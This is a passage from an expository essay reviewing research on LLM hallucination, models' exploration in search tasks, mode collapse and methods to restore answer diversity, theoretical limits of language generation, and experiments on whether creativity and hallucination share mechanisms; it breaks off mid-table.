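Lowering the temperature has an uneven effect on invented package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open models in four programming languages. Going from a temperature of 1 to 0 lowered the average share of invented names only from 29.7% to 25.6%. The share fell from 47% to 23% for one Qwen model but rose from 39% to 52% for the smallest DeepSeek model. The average may understate the effect, because two models have identical results at both settings in all four languages, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

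Spracklen and colleagues found that all the models they tested invented more names as the temperature rose. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1 and steeply between 1 and 2, with GPT-3.5 reaching 31.8%. At the highest settings, open models produced more invented names than real ones.

Zheng and colleagues found that temperature had no significant effect in Rust. One Qwen model's rate of invented names stayed at about 21% from a temperature of 0 to 5. A temperature of 5 would normally turn the text into nonsense, so another setting may have limited which tokens the program could draw. Even without this result, the other two studies show that sampling noise isn't the main source of invented names at ordinary temperatures.

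More randomness doesn't necessarily bring out the right answer either. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question that models had confidently gotten wrong. At temperatures up to 0.5, between 82% and 86% of the samples repeated the same wrong name or other entity. At 0.7, 68% did for a Mistral model and 72% for a Qwen model. The right answer appeared in fewer than 7.1% of samples. At 1.0, the wrong answer became less common, but the text became incoherent rather than more accurate.

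For the same reason, a high temperature doesn't reliably expose hallucinations. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher temperatures generally made answers more varied but didn't consistently improve detection. Some of the extra variation was unrelated to whether the model was hallucinating.

### Three ways to guess a birthday

Three hypothetical guessers each try to find a person's birthday among 365 dates. They don't remember their misses, so each guesser's average number of tries is one divided by their probability of guessing the true date on a single try.

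| Guesser | Probability of the true date | Average number of tries | Chance of success within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every date is equally likely | 1 in 365 | 365 | 24% |
| Informed: some probability on the true date | 1 in 100 | 100 | 63% |
| Misled: nearly all probability on wrong dates | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

A hallucination rate can't distinguish the informed guesser from the misled one. The informed guesser is still wrong 99% of the time, and anyone who looked at a single answer would call it a hallucination, yet it searches more than three times as fast as chance. The misled guesser may look no worse on a single answer, but it is more than 2,700 times slower than chance.

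Temperature also affects the three guessers differently. If we consider only the dates, a very high temperature turns all three into the uniform guesser, which would improve the misled guesser and make the informed one worse. A real model has tens of thousands of other tokens to choose from, so it would probably stop producing dates before its guesses became uniform.

A language model can resemble any of the three, depending on the question:

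- It comes closest to the uniform guesser on arbitrary facts that its training data didn't contain, which are the ones the statistical bound on rare facts concerns. Even then, it is unlikely to be perfectly uniform. It may well favour dates that are common in text, such as 1 January.
- It resembles the informed guesser when it has partial knowledge. It may have seen the fact once or twice, or know something that narrows the range, as with the dissertation titles.
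- It resembles the misled guesser when a strong association points to the wrong answer. Llama's answer that Greenland's national animal is the Arctic fox may be an example.

Averages over many questions hide these differences. Suppose a model has a 14% chance of answering one question correctly and a 0.01% chance on another. It needs about 7 tries on average to get the first right and 10,000 to get the second right. The average chance is about 7%, close to the upper limit in *The Alignment Paradox*, which might suggest that about 14 tries are enough.

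### How much is scattered and how much is fixed?

Researchers could test this directly by measuring how often two wrong answers to the same question match. They could collect questions from ordinary use, sample perhaps 50 answers to each at the temperature users normally get, and group the answers by meaning. For each question, the match rate is the sum of w² over the groups of wrong answers, where w is a group's share of all the wrong answers.

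For the uniform guesser, the match rate is 1/364, or about 0.3%. If one wrong date makes up 90% of the wrong answers and the rest are scattered, the rate is about 81%. Dividing one by the match rate gives the effective number of different guesses, which is 364 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. This measure would give partial credit to an answer that a model repeats most of the time, unlike the all-or-nothing test that Tan and colleagues used.

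The same samples would show how often the right answer appears, and so whether the variety would help a searcher. Repeating the test with reworded questions would separate errors that occur with only one wording from those that persist across wordings. Repeating it on several models would show which errors they share.

The researchers would need to publish the match rate for each question, or at least the full range, because the average could be misleading. In the package study, hardly any of the invented names came back about half the time, even though that was the average.

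## How well do models explore when exploring is the task?

Researchers have tested models on tasks that reward exploring, such as choosing experiments, searching a maze and suggesting ideas. Some models explore far better than chance, but many do worse than an agent that moves at random. Repeated errors on factual questions don't show how a model behaves when variety is useful, because a question about someone's birthday, for example, has only one right answer.

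### Three ways to explore

Psychologists distinguish random exploration, in which choices vary by chance, from directed exploration, in which people choose an option because they know little about it. Pan and colleagues add empowerment, which means favouring choices that make more choices possible later. A visitor looking for good restaurants in a new city could pick names at random from a list, try a district because they know nothing about it, or buy a bus pass to reach more of the city.

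Only random exploration fits unstructured search. Directed exploration and empowerment help when the search has structure, so that one trial can give information about others or make them possible. Raising the temperature makes a model's choices more random but doesn't direct them.

A common test is the "bandit" problem, a repeated choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. According to *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025), Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues found in 2024 that models could explore in such problems, but the results depended heavily on complex prompts and summaries of earlier plays.

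Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with people who had played the same games, in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. With two slot machines whose average payouts stayed fixed, models that reasoned before choosing did about as much random and directed exploration as people. With four machines whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds, the models' directed exploration was less effective, and people lost the least.

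### Choosing experiments in biochemistry

The most detailed evidence on recent models comes from *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), which had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments from seven sets of published results. One set covers a chemical reaction with 4 bases, 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the metal catalyst), 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures, or 1,728 combinations. Each model picked five combinations at a time for ten rounds and saw the results after each round, so it could test only 50, or about 3%.

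Akke and colleagues scored each search on a scale where random selection gets 0 and the best statistical method for that dataset gets 1. Given the full chemical names, the models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but no set-up matched that method on average.

To see how the models searched, Akke and colleagues used a separate statistical model to estimate two numbers for every untested candidate: its expected result μ and the uncertainty σ of that estimate. They then assumed that the probability of choosing a candidate was proportional to

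exp(Vμ + Uσ),

and found the values of V and U that best fitted each searcher's choices. A high V means that the searcher goes for good expected results, and a high U means that it seeks out uncertainty, as directed exploration does. The language models had a lower U than every statistical method that makes predictions, including a "greedy" one that simply picks the best expected result.

Yet 92% of the models' written reasoning mentioned exploring. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how strongly each piece of reasoning favoured exploration. These ratings didn't correlate with how much the chosen experiments differed from earlier ones or how rare their ingredients were, and correlated only weakly with how many ingredients were new. The models usually did choose the candidates they had described as exploratory, but those candidates weren't very different from what they had already tried. For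 instance, a model might describe testing a familiar recipe at a new temperature as exploration, though this changes only one of the five components.

Reasoning before answering made the models stay even closer to earlier experiments, and telling them to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty didn't help either. Sasso and colleagues had found that explicit instructions to explore helped older models with bandits, but where to explore is obvious when there are only a few machines. In a space of 1,728 combinations, a model also has to work out which ones would be informative.

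A tool that estimated uncertainty closed about half the gap in U between the models and the statistical methods that seek uncertainty. It also made the ratings correlate with all three measures of exploration. When Akke and colleagues removed the earlier results from the prompt but still let the tool learn from them, the models sought uncertainty about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard statistical method for balancing exploration against good expected results.

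Akke and colleagues conclude that models are "context-sticky", meaning that their choices cluster around whatever examples the prompt contains. Here the memory of past trials steered the models away from untried candidates, when it should steer a searcher towards them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models in these runs also lost the ability to filter the tool's suggestions, so some of the extra exploration may have come from the tool. The extra exploration also didn't reliably improve the results, perhaps because searching near a good candidate works well on some of the datasets.

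### Games and mazes

In *Little Alchemy 2*, the game Pan and colleagues used, players combine elements, starting with water, fire, earth and air. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, or about one in 75. Empowerment matters because some elements lead to many more new elements than others do. "Human" leads to 83, for example, and "alien" to one.

In 500 trials, people discovered 42 elements on average. Llama 3.1 8B found 9, Llama 3.1 70B found 25 and GPT-4o found 35, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177. The weaker models mostly tried elements they had used less often and gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Higher temperatures made the other models try more new pairs, but most of those pairs failed.

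Pan and colleagues suggest that these models "think too fast". In the 70B model, the signal most closely related to uncertainty appeared in layer 2 and the one for empowerment in layer 72, so the model may settle on a choice before empowerment can affect it. That would also explain why o1 did well, since it can write out its reasoning before choosing. The researchers couldn't inspect o1, though. Or o1 may have known more of the answers, since the game's rules often follow common sense and players have published lists of combinations online.

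Prior knowledge helps less in mazes, and a random walk is a simple baseline. In *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025) asked models to find valuable balls hidden in a grid of rooms. They measured how much reward each model collected and how much a perfect player could have collected knowing only what that model had discovered.

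| Agent | Share of the grid explored | Reward collected | Reward for a perfect player with the same knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 69% | 3.1 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 11.4 | 14.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | 9.9 | 16.1 |
| Mistral Large | 79% | 13.9 | 19.2 |
| o1-mini | 88% | 11.8 | 19.4 |

GPT-4o collected over three times as much reward as the random walk but saw less of the grid. It kept returning to rewards it had already found, which worked well for collecting them but poorly for finding better ones. A perfect player would have learned as much useful information from the random walk's exploration as from GPT-4o's.

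Some newer models change this result. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine models on three 19-by-21 grids, where each step reveals only the nearby cells. In 400 steps, random moves revealed 54%, 46% and 36% of the three grids, while GPT-5 revealed 100%, 100% and 89%. With five example moves in the prompt, GPT-5 revealed all three grids completely.

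Without examples, six of the nine models did worse than random on the first two grids, and five did on the third. Many tended to move up and right, and got stuck in corners for dozens of steps. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before answering, revealed only 44% of the easiest grid, so reasoning alone doesn't explain GPT-5's success. The game shows the model an updated map every turn, so the model doesn't have to keep track of where it has been.

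Other tests still find wasted steps in strong models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models backtrack unnecessarily in partly hidden grids. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), models move around a mostly hidden image of a handwritten digit. GPT-5.6-Terra returned to places it had already seen in 46% of its moves on one version, while Gemini 3 models tended to stop early. On an easier version, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw 58% of the digit's strokes when the prompt contained every earlier view and 72% when it contained a map instead. This is consistent with the biochemistry result, in that a record of past trials seems to help more when something other than the model has turned it into a summary of what remains unknown.

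### How often models repeat ideas

A request for ideas has no hidden target, so exploring well means covering much of the range of possible answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored the similarity of answers with an embedding, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

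These scores exaggerate the repetition. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even if they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

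Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted 750 metaphors about time, from 15 newer models, by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and a glacier in 2.9%. The models can produce unusual metaphors, but someone drawing from this pool would need about 34 responses on average to get a glacier. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

One objection to Jiang and colleagues' study is that it didn't compare the models with people, who have also been comparing time to a river since antiquity. Luo, King and colleagues make such a comparison in *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*. They looked at five answers to each of 100 prompts. All five were distinct for 82% of prompts when people answered, but for only 15% when GPT-5.1 did. The comparison is a little unfair to a single model because five people have different backgrounds,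 but it is the relevant one for anyone who would otherwise ask a group of people.

Models' research ideas may be similarly narrow. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) cites Tang and Yang's finding that these ideas converge on the centre of the existing literature.

### Why training favours the typical answer

One explanation blames the human ratings used in post-training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text, so training rewards a model for being typical as well as for being useful. In their account, the reward for a response is

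true usefulness + α × log(probability of the response under the base model),

plus random noise. If α is greater than zero, the more typical of two equally useful responses earns more. They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so the raters did favour typical text.

Post-training tries to raise the reward, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to the base model. Among equally useful responses, the best solution makes each one's probability proportional to

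(base-model probability)^(1 + α/β).

Suppose a base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%. Drawing the third joke now takes 46 tries on average instead of 10. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would have the same effect on these three jokes.

Raising the temperature afterwards doesn't cleanly undo this, because temperature acts on single tokens rather than whole answers. The ratings show that the bias exists, but not how much of the sameness it causes. Some of the sameness must come from the training text, where rivers are already the usual metaphor for time.

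### Getting the variety back

*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy of the same name. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. A typical list of five contains different jokes, even if the most typical single joke is always the same. In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request, and in one comparison it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

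Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. For questions with many correct answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers without probabilities. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o gave 93% of the correct ones without probabilities and 87% with them. When the instruction was in the system prompt, it gave 76% without probabilities and 78% with them.

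Short lists also run out of new ideas if a user keeps asking. Luo and colleagues get around this by adding randomness from outside the model. Their program puts a random common noun before the request and starts each sentence of the response with the first three letters of a random word, leaving the model to complete the word. If the request is for a world history topic, "food" and "Pas" might lead to "Pasta and the silk road", and "sky" and "Tib" to "Tibetan sky burials".

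When asked 1,000 times for five interesting battlefields, GPT-5.1 named only 19 different ones with the ordinary method, all in Europe and America, and 1,307 from around the world with a new method. The share of relevant answers fell only from 100% to 98%. Across 50 other topics, the ordinary method covered only 30% to 40% of the groups of ideas that the new method found. Newer models gave a narrower range of answers than older ones with the ordinary method but gained more from the new one.

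This method comes closer than the other systems to Campbell's blind variation within a promising range, because the random letters supply the variation and the model turns them into something relevant. It also shows that variety can come from sources other than hallucination, since a random word can move a model away from its usual answers. But the method provides only variety. Luo and colleagues correct the output's grammar but deliberately leave out fact-checking, because a model asked to correct facts tends to restore the conventional answer.

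### When a narrow search beats a random one

A narrow search is like the informed birthday guesser's when its range includes the answer, and like the misled guesser's when it doesn't. Suppose a model searches the 1,728 reactions, giving 99% of its probability evenly to 100 familiar ones and spreading the remaining 1% over the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that exactly one reaction is the target and that each guess is independent of earlier ones, both for the model and for a random searcher.

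| Search | Average number of tries | Chance of success within 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,728 | 2.9% |
| Narrow, target among the familiar 100 | 101 | 39% |
| Narrow, target elsewhere | 162,800 | 0.03% |

Which search is better depends on how often the target is familiar and how long the search can last. With a budget of 50 tries, the narrow search succeeds more often if the target is among the familiar 100 at least about 7% of the time. If the search must continue until it succeeds, the narrow one needs fewer tries on average only if the target is familiar about 99% of the time, because it takes so long to find the rare unfamiliar target. A narrow model is therefore a good choice for a few quick attempts, but risky for a long search for something unusual. *PRISM* (2026) similarly argues that repeated sampling keeps following the same paths, which makes rare but better answers harder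 to find.

Besides searching too narrowly, language models can avoid the best option. In Akke and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand that gave the best results in one reaction, with or without reasoning and tools. Random search would have tried it in about one experiment in 12.

An experiment could find the crossover by changing how familiar the best answer looks while keeping the results the same. Akke and colleagues' datasets would suit this because they already include the result of nearly every combination. Researchers would first show a model the chemical names without any results and record how often it proposed each ligand. They would then swap the ligands' names and descriptions, so that the best results sometimes belonged to a popular ligand and sometimes to one the model rarely proposed. Random search would need the same number of experiments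 on average in every version. The crossover is the level of popularity below which the model needs more experiments than random search.

The study's "blind" prompts, which replace the chemistry with unrelated labels such as cars and birds, would show how the model searches without any expectations. Repeating the experiment with different budgets would test whether narrowness does more harm in longer searches, and adding random words to the prompt would show whether outside randomness moves the crossover. Swapping names makes the chemistry false, however, whereas a real surprise would still obey chemical laws. Comparing the swapped cases with reactions whose best ligand surprised chemists could show whether this difference affects the results.

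## Is error the price of novelty?

Luo and colleagues' random words made GPT-5.1's answers much more varied and only slightly less relevant, though nobody checked whether the answers were factually correct. Altman's remark about hallucination implies that models must give up much more to produce new ideas. Computer scientists have partly answered whether novelty requires error by studying an idealized game, where they can prove which combinations of accuracy and range are possible. Experiments on real models have produced two results that seem to conflict.

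### Generation as a game

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, reduced text generation to a game between an adversary and a generator. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, and hallucinating means producing a string outside the set. The generator knows a list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly chooses one of them, K, and reveals its strings one by one in any order, leaving none out. After each string, the generator has to output a string of K that the adversary hasn't revealed yet. Nobody tells it whether it was right. It wins, or "generates in the limit", if it makes only a finite number of mistakes, so that from some point on every output is new and valid.

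A simplified version of one of their examples uses whole numbers as the strings. One candidate language contains all the whole numbers, including negative ones. Each of the others contains only the whole numbers from some floor upward, such as −2 and everything above it. Suppose the adversary has revealed 0, 1, −1, 2 and −2. K might have a floor at −2 or lower, or no floor. A player who had to name K could never be sure of the answer, because as soon as the player settled on a floor of −2, the adversary could reveal −3, and so on forever. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed decades ago that naming the language is impossible for all but very restricted lists of candidates.

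Generating is easier, because a cautious generator can always output the number just above the highest one revealed, which belongs to every candidate that fits the evidence. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a winning strategy exists for every countable list of candidates (one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on).

The cautious generator never makes a mistake, but in this run it never outputs a negative number, even if K contains all of them. The general strategy in the proof has the same weakness. Because it can never determine which candidate is K, it keeps switching to smaller ones, and its outputs may shrink to a vanishing fraction of the valid ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early, overly broad guesses to hallucination and its later narrowness to mode collapse.

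A slightly bolder generator does much better in this example. Each time the adversary reveals a new lowest number, the generator outputs the number just below it. If K has a floor, the generator makes exactly one mistake, when the adversary reveals that floor. If K has no floor, the generator makes no mistakes and keeps producing negative numbers. Breadth therefore requires accepting some risk of error here, but at most one mistake.

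### How much breadth validity allows

Errors are harder to avoid if we require full breadth. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) considers a generator that learns from random samples of K. As the number of samples grows, the strings it can produce must come to include every unseen string of K and nothing invalid. The paper proves that this is impossible for most lists of candidates, at least for a large class of generators that includes models predicting the next token.

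For example, suppose K is a set of whole numbers and the lowest number in the sample is −50. A model that gives −51 any probability hallucinates if −50 is the lowest number in K, but a model that gives it none misses valid strings if K has no lowest number. To get the range exactly right, a model must in effect identify K, which Gold and Angluin found to be mostly impossible.

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, set a weaker requirement. They put the strings of K in a fixed order and measured the generator's density, which is the share of the first n strings that it ever produces, as n grows without limit. The even numbers have a density of 1/2 among the positive whole numbers. No generator can guarantee a density above 1/2, because the adversary can always reveal the earliest string that neither player has produced, and so claim half the strings. Kleinberg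 and Wei found a strategy that makes finitely many mistakes and guarantees a density of at least 1/8 for every countable list of languages. They later raised the guarantee to 1/2. In this game, then, a generator can eventually stop making mistakes and still achieve the highest density that any generator can guarantee.

These results assume that the adversary eventually reveals everything. If it reveals only part of K, with density α, the best possible guarantee falls to α/2, according to *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025). *Flood and Harvest* (2026) applies this version to mathematics, where the revealed part is the literature, the valuable statements people have already written down. If the literature held a tenth of all valuable statements, a generator could count on producing a twentieth of them. The paper's subtitle refers to the "provable necessity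 of trivia" for generating valuable mathematics. Trivial statements can be true, so generating them would waste effort but not necessarily introduce errors.

But a generator might produce half of all valid strings and still neglect certain topics or styles. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) therefore measures coverage within every large region of a language. By this stricter measure, guaranteed coverage falls to zero for some lists of candidates. When the strings lie in a space of two or more dimensions, as text does inside a language model, the best generator for one target may have to do worse on another, so its designer has to choose which targets matter most. If discoveries tend to lie in neglected regions, these gaps matter more than average coverage.

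### What tolerating errors buys

All these generators eventually stop making mistakes. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let a generator make mistakes forever, as long as they stay below some share of its outputs. They found lists of candidates for which no generator can succeed with finitely many mistakes, but some generator can succeed if its share of mistakes only has to shrink towards zero.

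Their example is a tree that splits in two at every level. Each branching point at level d holds d strings, and each language consists of all the strings along one endless path down from the top. When the adversary reveals one string from a branching point at level 5, the other four must also be valid, so the generator can output one of them. The generator has to guess which way the path goes next only when the adversary reveals the last string at a branching point, and the adversary can then always go the other way.

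These mistakes never end, but they become rarer because the branching points hold more and more strings. The adversary needs at least 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2 steps to use up m branching points, so a million steps allow at most 1,413 mistakes, or 0.14% of steps.

The generator in this example makes mistakes because the rules require an output at every step, not because it is exploring. It can detect when it is guessing, but it learns nothing from a wrong guess because it gets no signal that the guess was wrong. If it could abstain instead of guessing, it would make no errors and lose only an occasional lucky guess. The example therefore fits the rewarded-guessing view better than the exploration view.

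Allowing more errors doesn't always help, either. Panigrahi and colleagues constructed a list for which a generator can win with finitely many mistakes but covers only a vanishing share of the language, and no error rate, however high, increases that share. In an even worse case, K can be any infinite set of positive whole numbers. The adversary can then always reveal a number larger than anything the generator has said, so the generator never gets an answer right.

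They also proved a more general result. For any error rate above zero and any density up to 1/2, there is a list of candidates that requires at least that error rate and on which no generator can exceed that density, whatever its error rate. There is therefore no general rule for how much breadth a generator can gain by making more mistakes.

### From the game to real models

Making errors forever helps a generator only when the collection of languages is uncountable, meaning too large to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. For countable collections, a generator can reach a density of 1/2 with finitely many mistakes. The languages that computer programs can recognize form a countable collection, because we can number the programs. The tree example therefore does not seem to be a reason for a real model to keep making errors.

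The positive result for countable lists also has a weakness. A strategy that makes finitely many mistakes may still make more than anyone could see in a lifetime, and the theorems about infinite lists don't bound the number. The result holds only in the limit, which no language model in use today has reached.

The most important assumption is that the generator sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if it also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid, it can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list. In the whole-number game, learning that −50 is valid and −51 is not establishes where the floor is. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training could supply such negative examples. Their impossibility result, like the classification bound for base models, is about learning from correct text alone, so we can't simply apply it to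 a system that has a test.

The generator in the game also cannot mark an output as a guess. Every output counts as an assertion, so the theorems apply equally to proposing a false statement and to claiming that it is true. Bown's reply to Altman rests on the distinction between the two.

### Weakening creativity inside a model

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for a trade-off by changing parts of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured creativity with two story-writing tests. In one, the model must write a short story from three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", while avoiding the obvious plot. A program scores the story's "surprise", the average change in meaning from one sentence to the next. In the other, GPT-4 judges stories that have to satisfy many constraints.

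The researchers tested the models' attention heads, which move information between words, and quarter-sections of the MLP blocks, which process each word separately. They ablated one part at a time, meaning they replaced its output with its average value. For each model, they picked the ten parts whose ablation reduced creativity most. They then ablated these one at a time while the model answered 2,000 questions from each of two factual tests, and counted each wrong answer as a hallucination.

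Ablating several of the ten parts improved the model's accuracy by much more than ablating most of 200 randomly chosen parts did. General changes in the model don't seem to explain this. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 6.50 to 6.51 in Qwen and from 6.40 to 6.41 in Llama, and the answers stayed about the same length. But Glazer and colleagues highlight only the parts of the ten that clearly beat the random ones, so the result shows that some parts affect both creativity and accuracy, without showing that creative parts generally cause errors.

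They also steered the models by adding or subtracting the average difference in internal activity between creative and plain stories. The table shows the strongest settings.

| Steering | More accurate model: right answers | More accurate model: surprise | Less accurate model: right answers | Less accurate model: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from creativity | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
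| None | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| Towards creativity | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Steering away from creativity raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points and reduced surprise by about a quarter. Steering towards it lowered accuracy by 6 points in one model and 11 in the other, but raised surprise by only 12% and 5%. At some weaker settings, surprise was lower than with no steering. In these stories, the extra errors brought very little extra novelty. The same direction had a larger effect on some other tests. For example, Llama's score for thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects rose from 19.3 to 28.6.

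The creativity direction was also similar to a "hallucination" direction, which the researchers built from right and wrong answers to factual questions. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. As a control, the researchers compared both directions with one that should be unrelated, which separates positive from negative film reviews. The similarities were close to zero in Llama, but −0.46 and −0.39 in Qwen, so part of Qwen's 0.74 may reflect something more general about how the model represents text.

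The accuracy results may have a simpler explanation than shared creativity. The creative prompt told the model to avoid the obvious reading of the three words, and the right answer to a trivia question is often the obvious one. Steering a model away from the obvious could produce wrong answers without making it more inventive in any useful sense. When asked to name the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*, Llama answered Greedo, but after one ablation it answered Jabba the Hutt. Ablation adds no facts, so the model must already have had the right answer and failed to produce it.

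Some of the corrected answers weren't false to begin with. When asked in which decade Parliament's New Model Army was created, Qwen first answered 1645. That is the right year, but it was marked wrong because the expected answer was "1640s". Since answers had to match the key exactly, part of the gain may come from better formatting.

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a "structural property" of how these models represent and generate text. Their data support the narrower claim that, in two fairly small models, some of the same internal parts affect both how surprising the stories are and how often short answers match the answer key. They acknowledge that the results might differ for larger models and for scientific ideas. Even if the overlap is real, developers needn't choose between novelty and accuracy, because they could steer a model one way for fiction and the other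 way for facts.

### Comparing 79 models

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination. Their benchmark, Whiteboard, scores both in the same response. Each prompt limits what the model may invent, and the benchmark counts anything that exceeds or contradicts those limits as hallucination.

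One story prompt described Priya, who has to get visitors out of a building with flickering lights and raised cracks in its marble floor. A model had her feel the cracks and use them as a map to the exit. This idea was new but used only what the prompt supplied, so it got a top score for imagination. Another prompt was about returning a lost pouch of coins. A model solved the problem by writing that the coins' weight identified a particular spice stall. Nothing in the prompt supported this, so it counted as a hallucination.

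Each of the 79 models answered the same 80 prompts once. For 55 prompts, the scores varied enough to calculate a correlation. In all 55, responses with higher imagination scores tended to have lower hallucination scores, and the median correlation was −0.63.

Much of this may follow from the definitions. An imaginative response needs support to score well, and a hallucination is something without support, so an unsupported invention tends to lower the imagination score and raise the hallucination score. To address this, Tang and colleagues also calculated scores without the final support check, and six of the negative links between particular kinds of imagination and hallucination remained. They also controlled for ingredients shared by both formulas. But formulas with no shared ingredients can still measure nearly the same thing, as "narrative support" and "unsupported detail" seem to do.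 Finding the pattern in 55 prompts doesn't remove the problem, because all the prompts use the same kind of scoring.

The human ratings show a weaker relationship. Two people rated 6,640 responses for imagination and unsupported content. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the benchmark's scores on each scale, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.69. But across models, the correlation between the average human ratings on the two scales was only −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to +0.11), compared with −0.41 for the benchmark's own scores. The human ratings are therefore consistent with a moderate negative relationship, or with none.

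General ability may also explain part of the pattern, since a more capable model can be better at both inventing things and following limits. Controlling for a measure of ability reduced the −0.41 to −0.09. That measure is partly based on imagination scores, so the control may remove too much. All 22 negative links that Tang and colleagues treat as their main evidence remained after the control.

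The −0.63 probably reflects differences between individual responses more than differences between models. Differences between prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variation in imagination scores, and consistent differences between models for only 0.41%. Among responses to the same prompt, the choice of model therefore explains less than 2% of the variation. Most of the rest depends on how a particular model handled a particular prompt. Responses did well on both scales when they stayed within the limits and badly on both when they broke them.

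Tang and colleagues changed nothing inside the models, and they acknowledge that their results are correlations. Their study therefore doesn't establish that making a model more imaginative would make it hallucinate less, as calling imagination an "antidote" suggests. It does show that a response can be inventive without making things up. It also gives little support to the idea that certain kinds of hallucination are especially productive, because the share of unsupported content that human raters judged the task to permit, about a fifth overall, was nearly the same for every kind.

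### Why both results can be true

The studies differ in almost everything except their vocabulary.

| | Glazer and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The internal activity of a single model | Responses from 79 different models |
| What counts as novelty | Surprising stories and unusual ideas | Inventions that the prompt permits |
| What counts as an error | A wrong answer to a separate factual question | Unsupported content in the same response |
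| Main result | More novelty goes with more error | More novelty goes with less error |

Two traits can be related one way within an individual and the opposite way across individuals. Any typist makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual, but fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled. Similarly, pushing a model to be more creative could increase its errors even if the most creative models make the fewest.

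The definitions alone could produce the difference. The surprise score mainly captures how unexpected an idea is. The Whiteboard imagination score also depends on whether the idea fits the task, which brings it closer to Simonton's definition of creativity. If a dragon appeared in Priya's story, the surprise score might rise, but the Whiteboard score should fall because the prompt didn't allow for dragons. Steering a model towards Glazer and colleagues' kind of creativity could therefore reduce Tang and colleagues' kind.

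### Do methods that reduce hallucination reduce creativity?

If errors and new ideas always came from the same source, any method that reduced one would reduce the other. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected this in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, but the results differed across the three methods they tested. They used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For programming problems, they measured novelty as the share of techniques in a solution that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions. For stories, they measured how rarely sequences of words were repeated.

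| Method | How it works | Change in novelty, programming | Change in novelty, stories |
|---|---|---|---|
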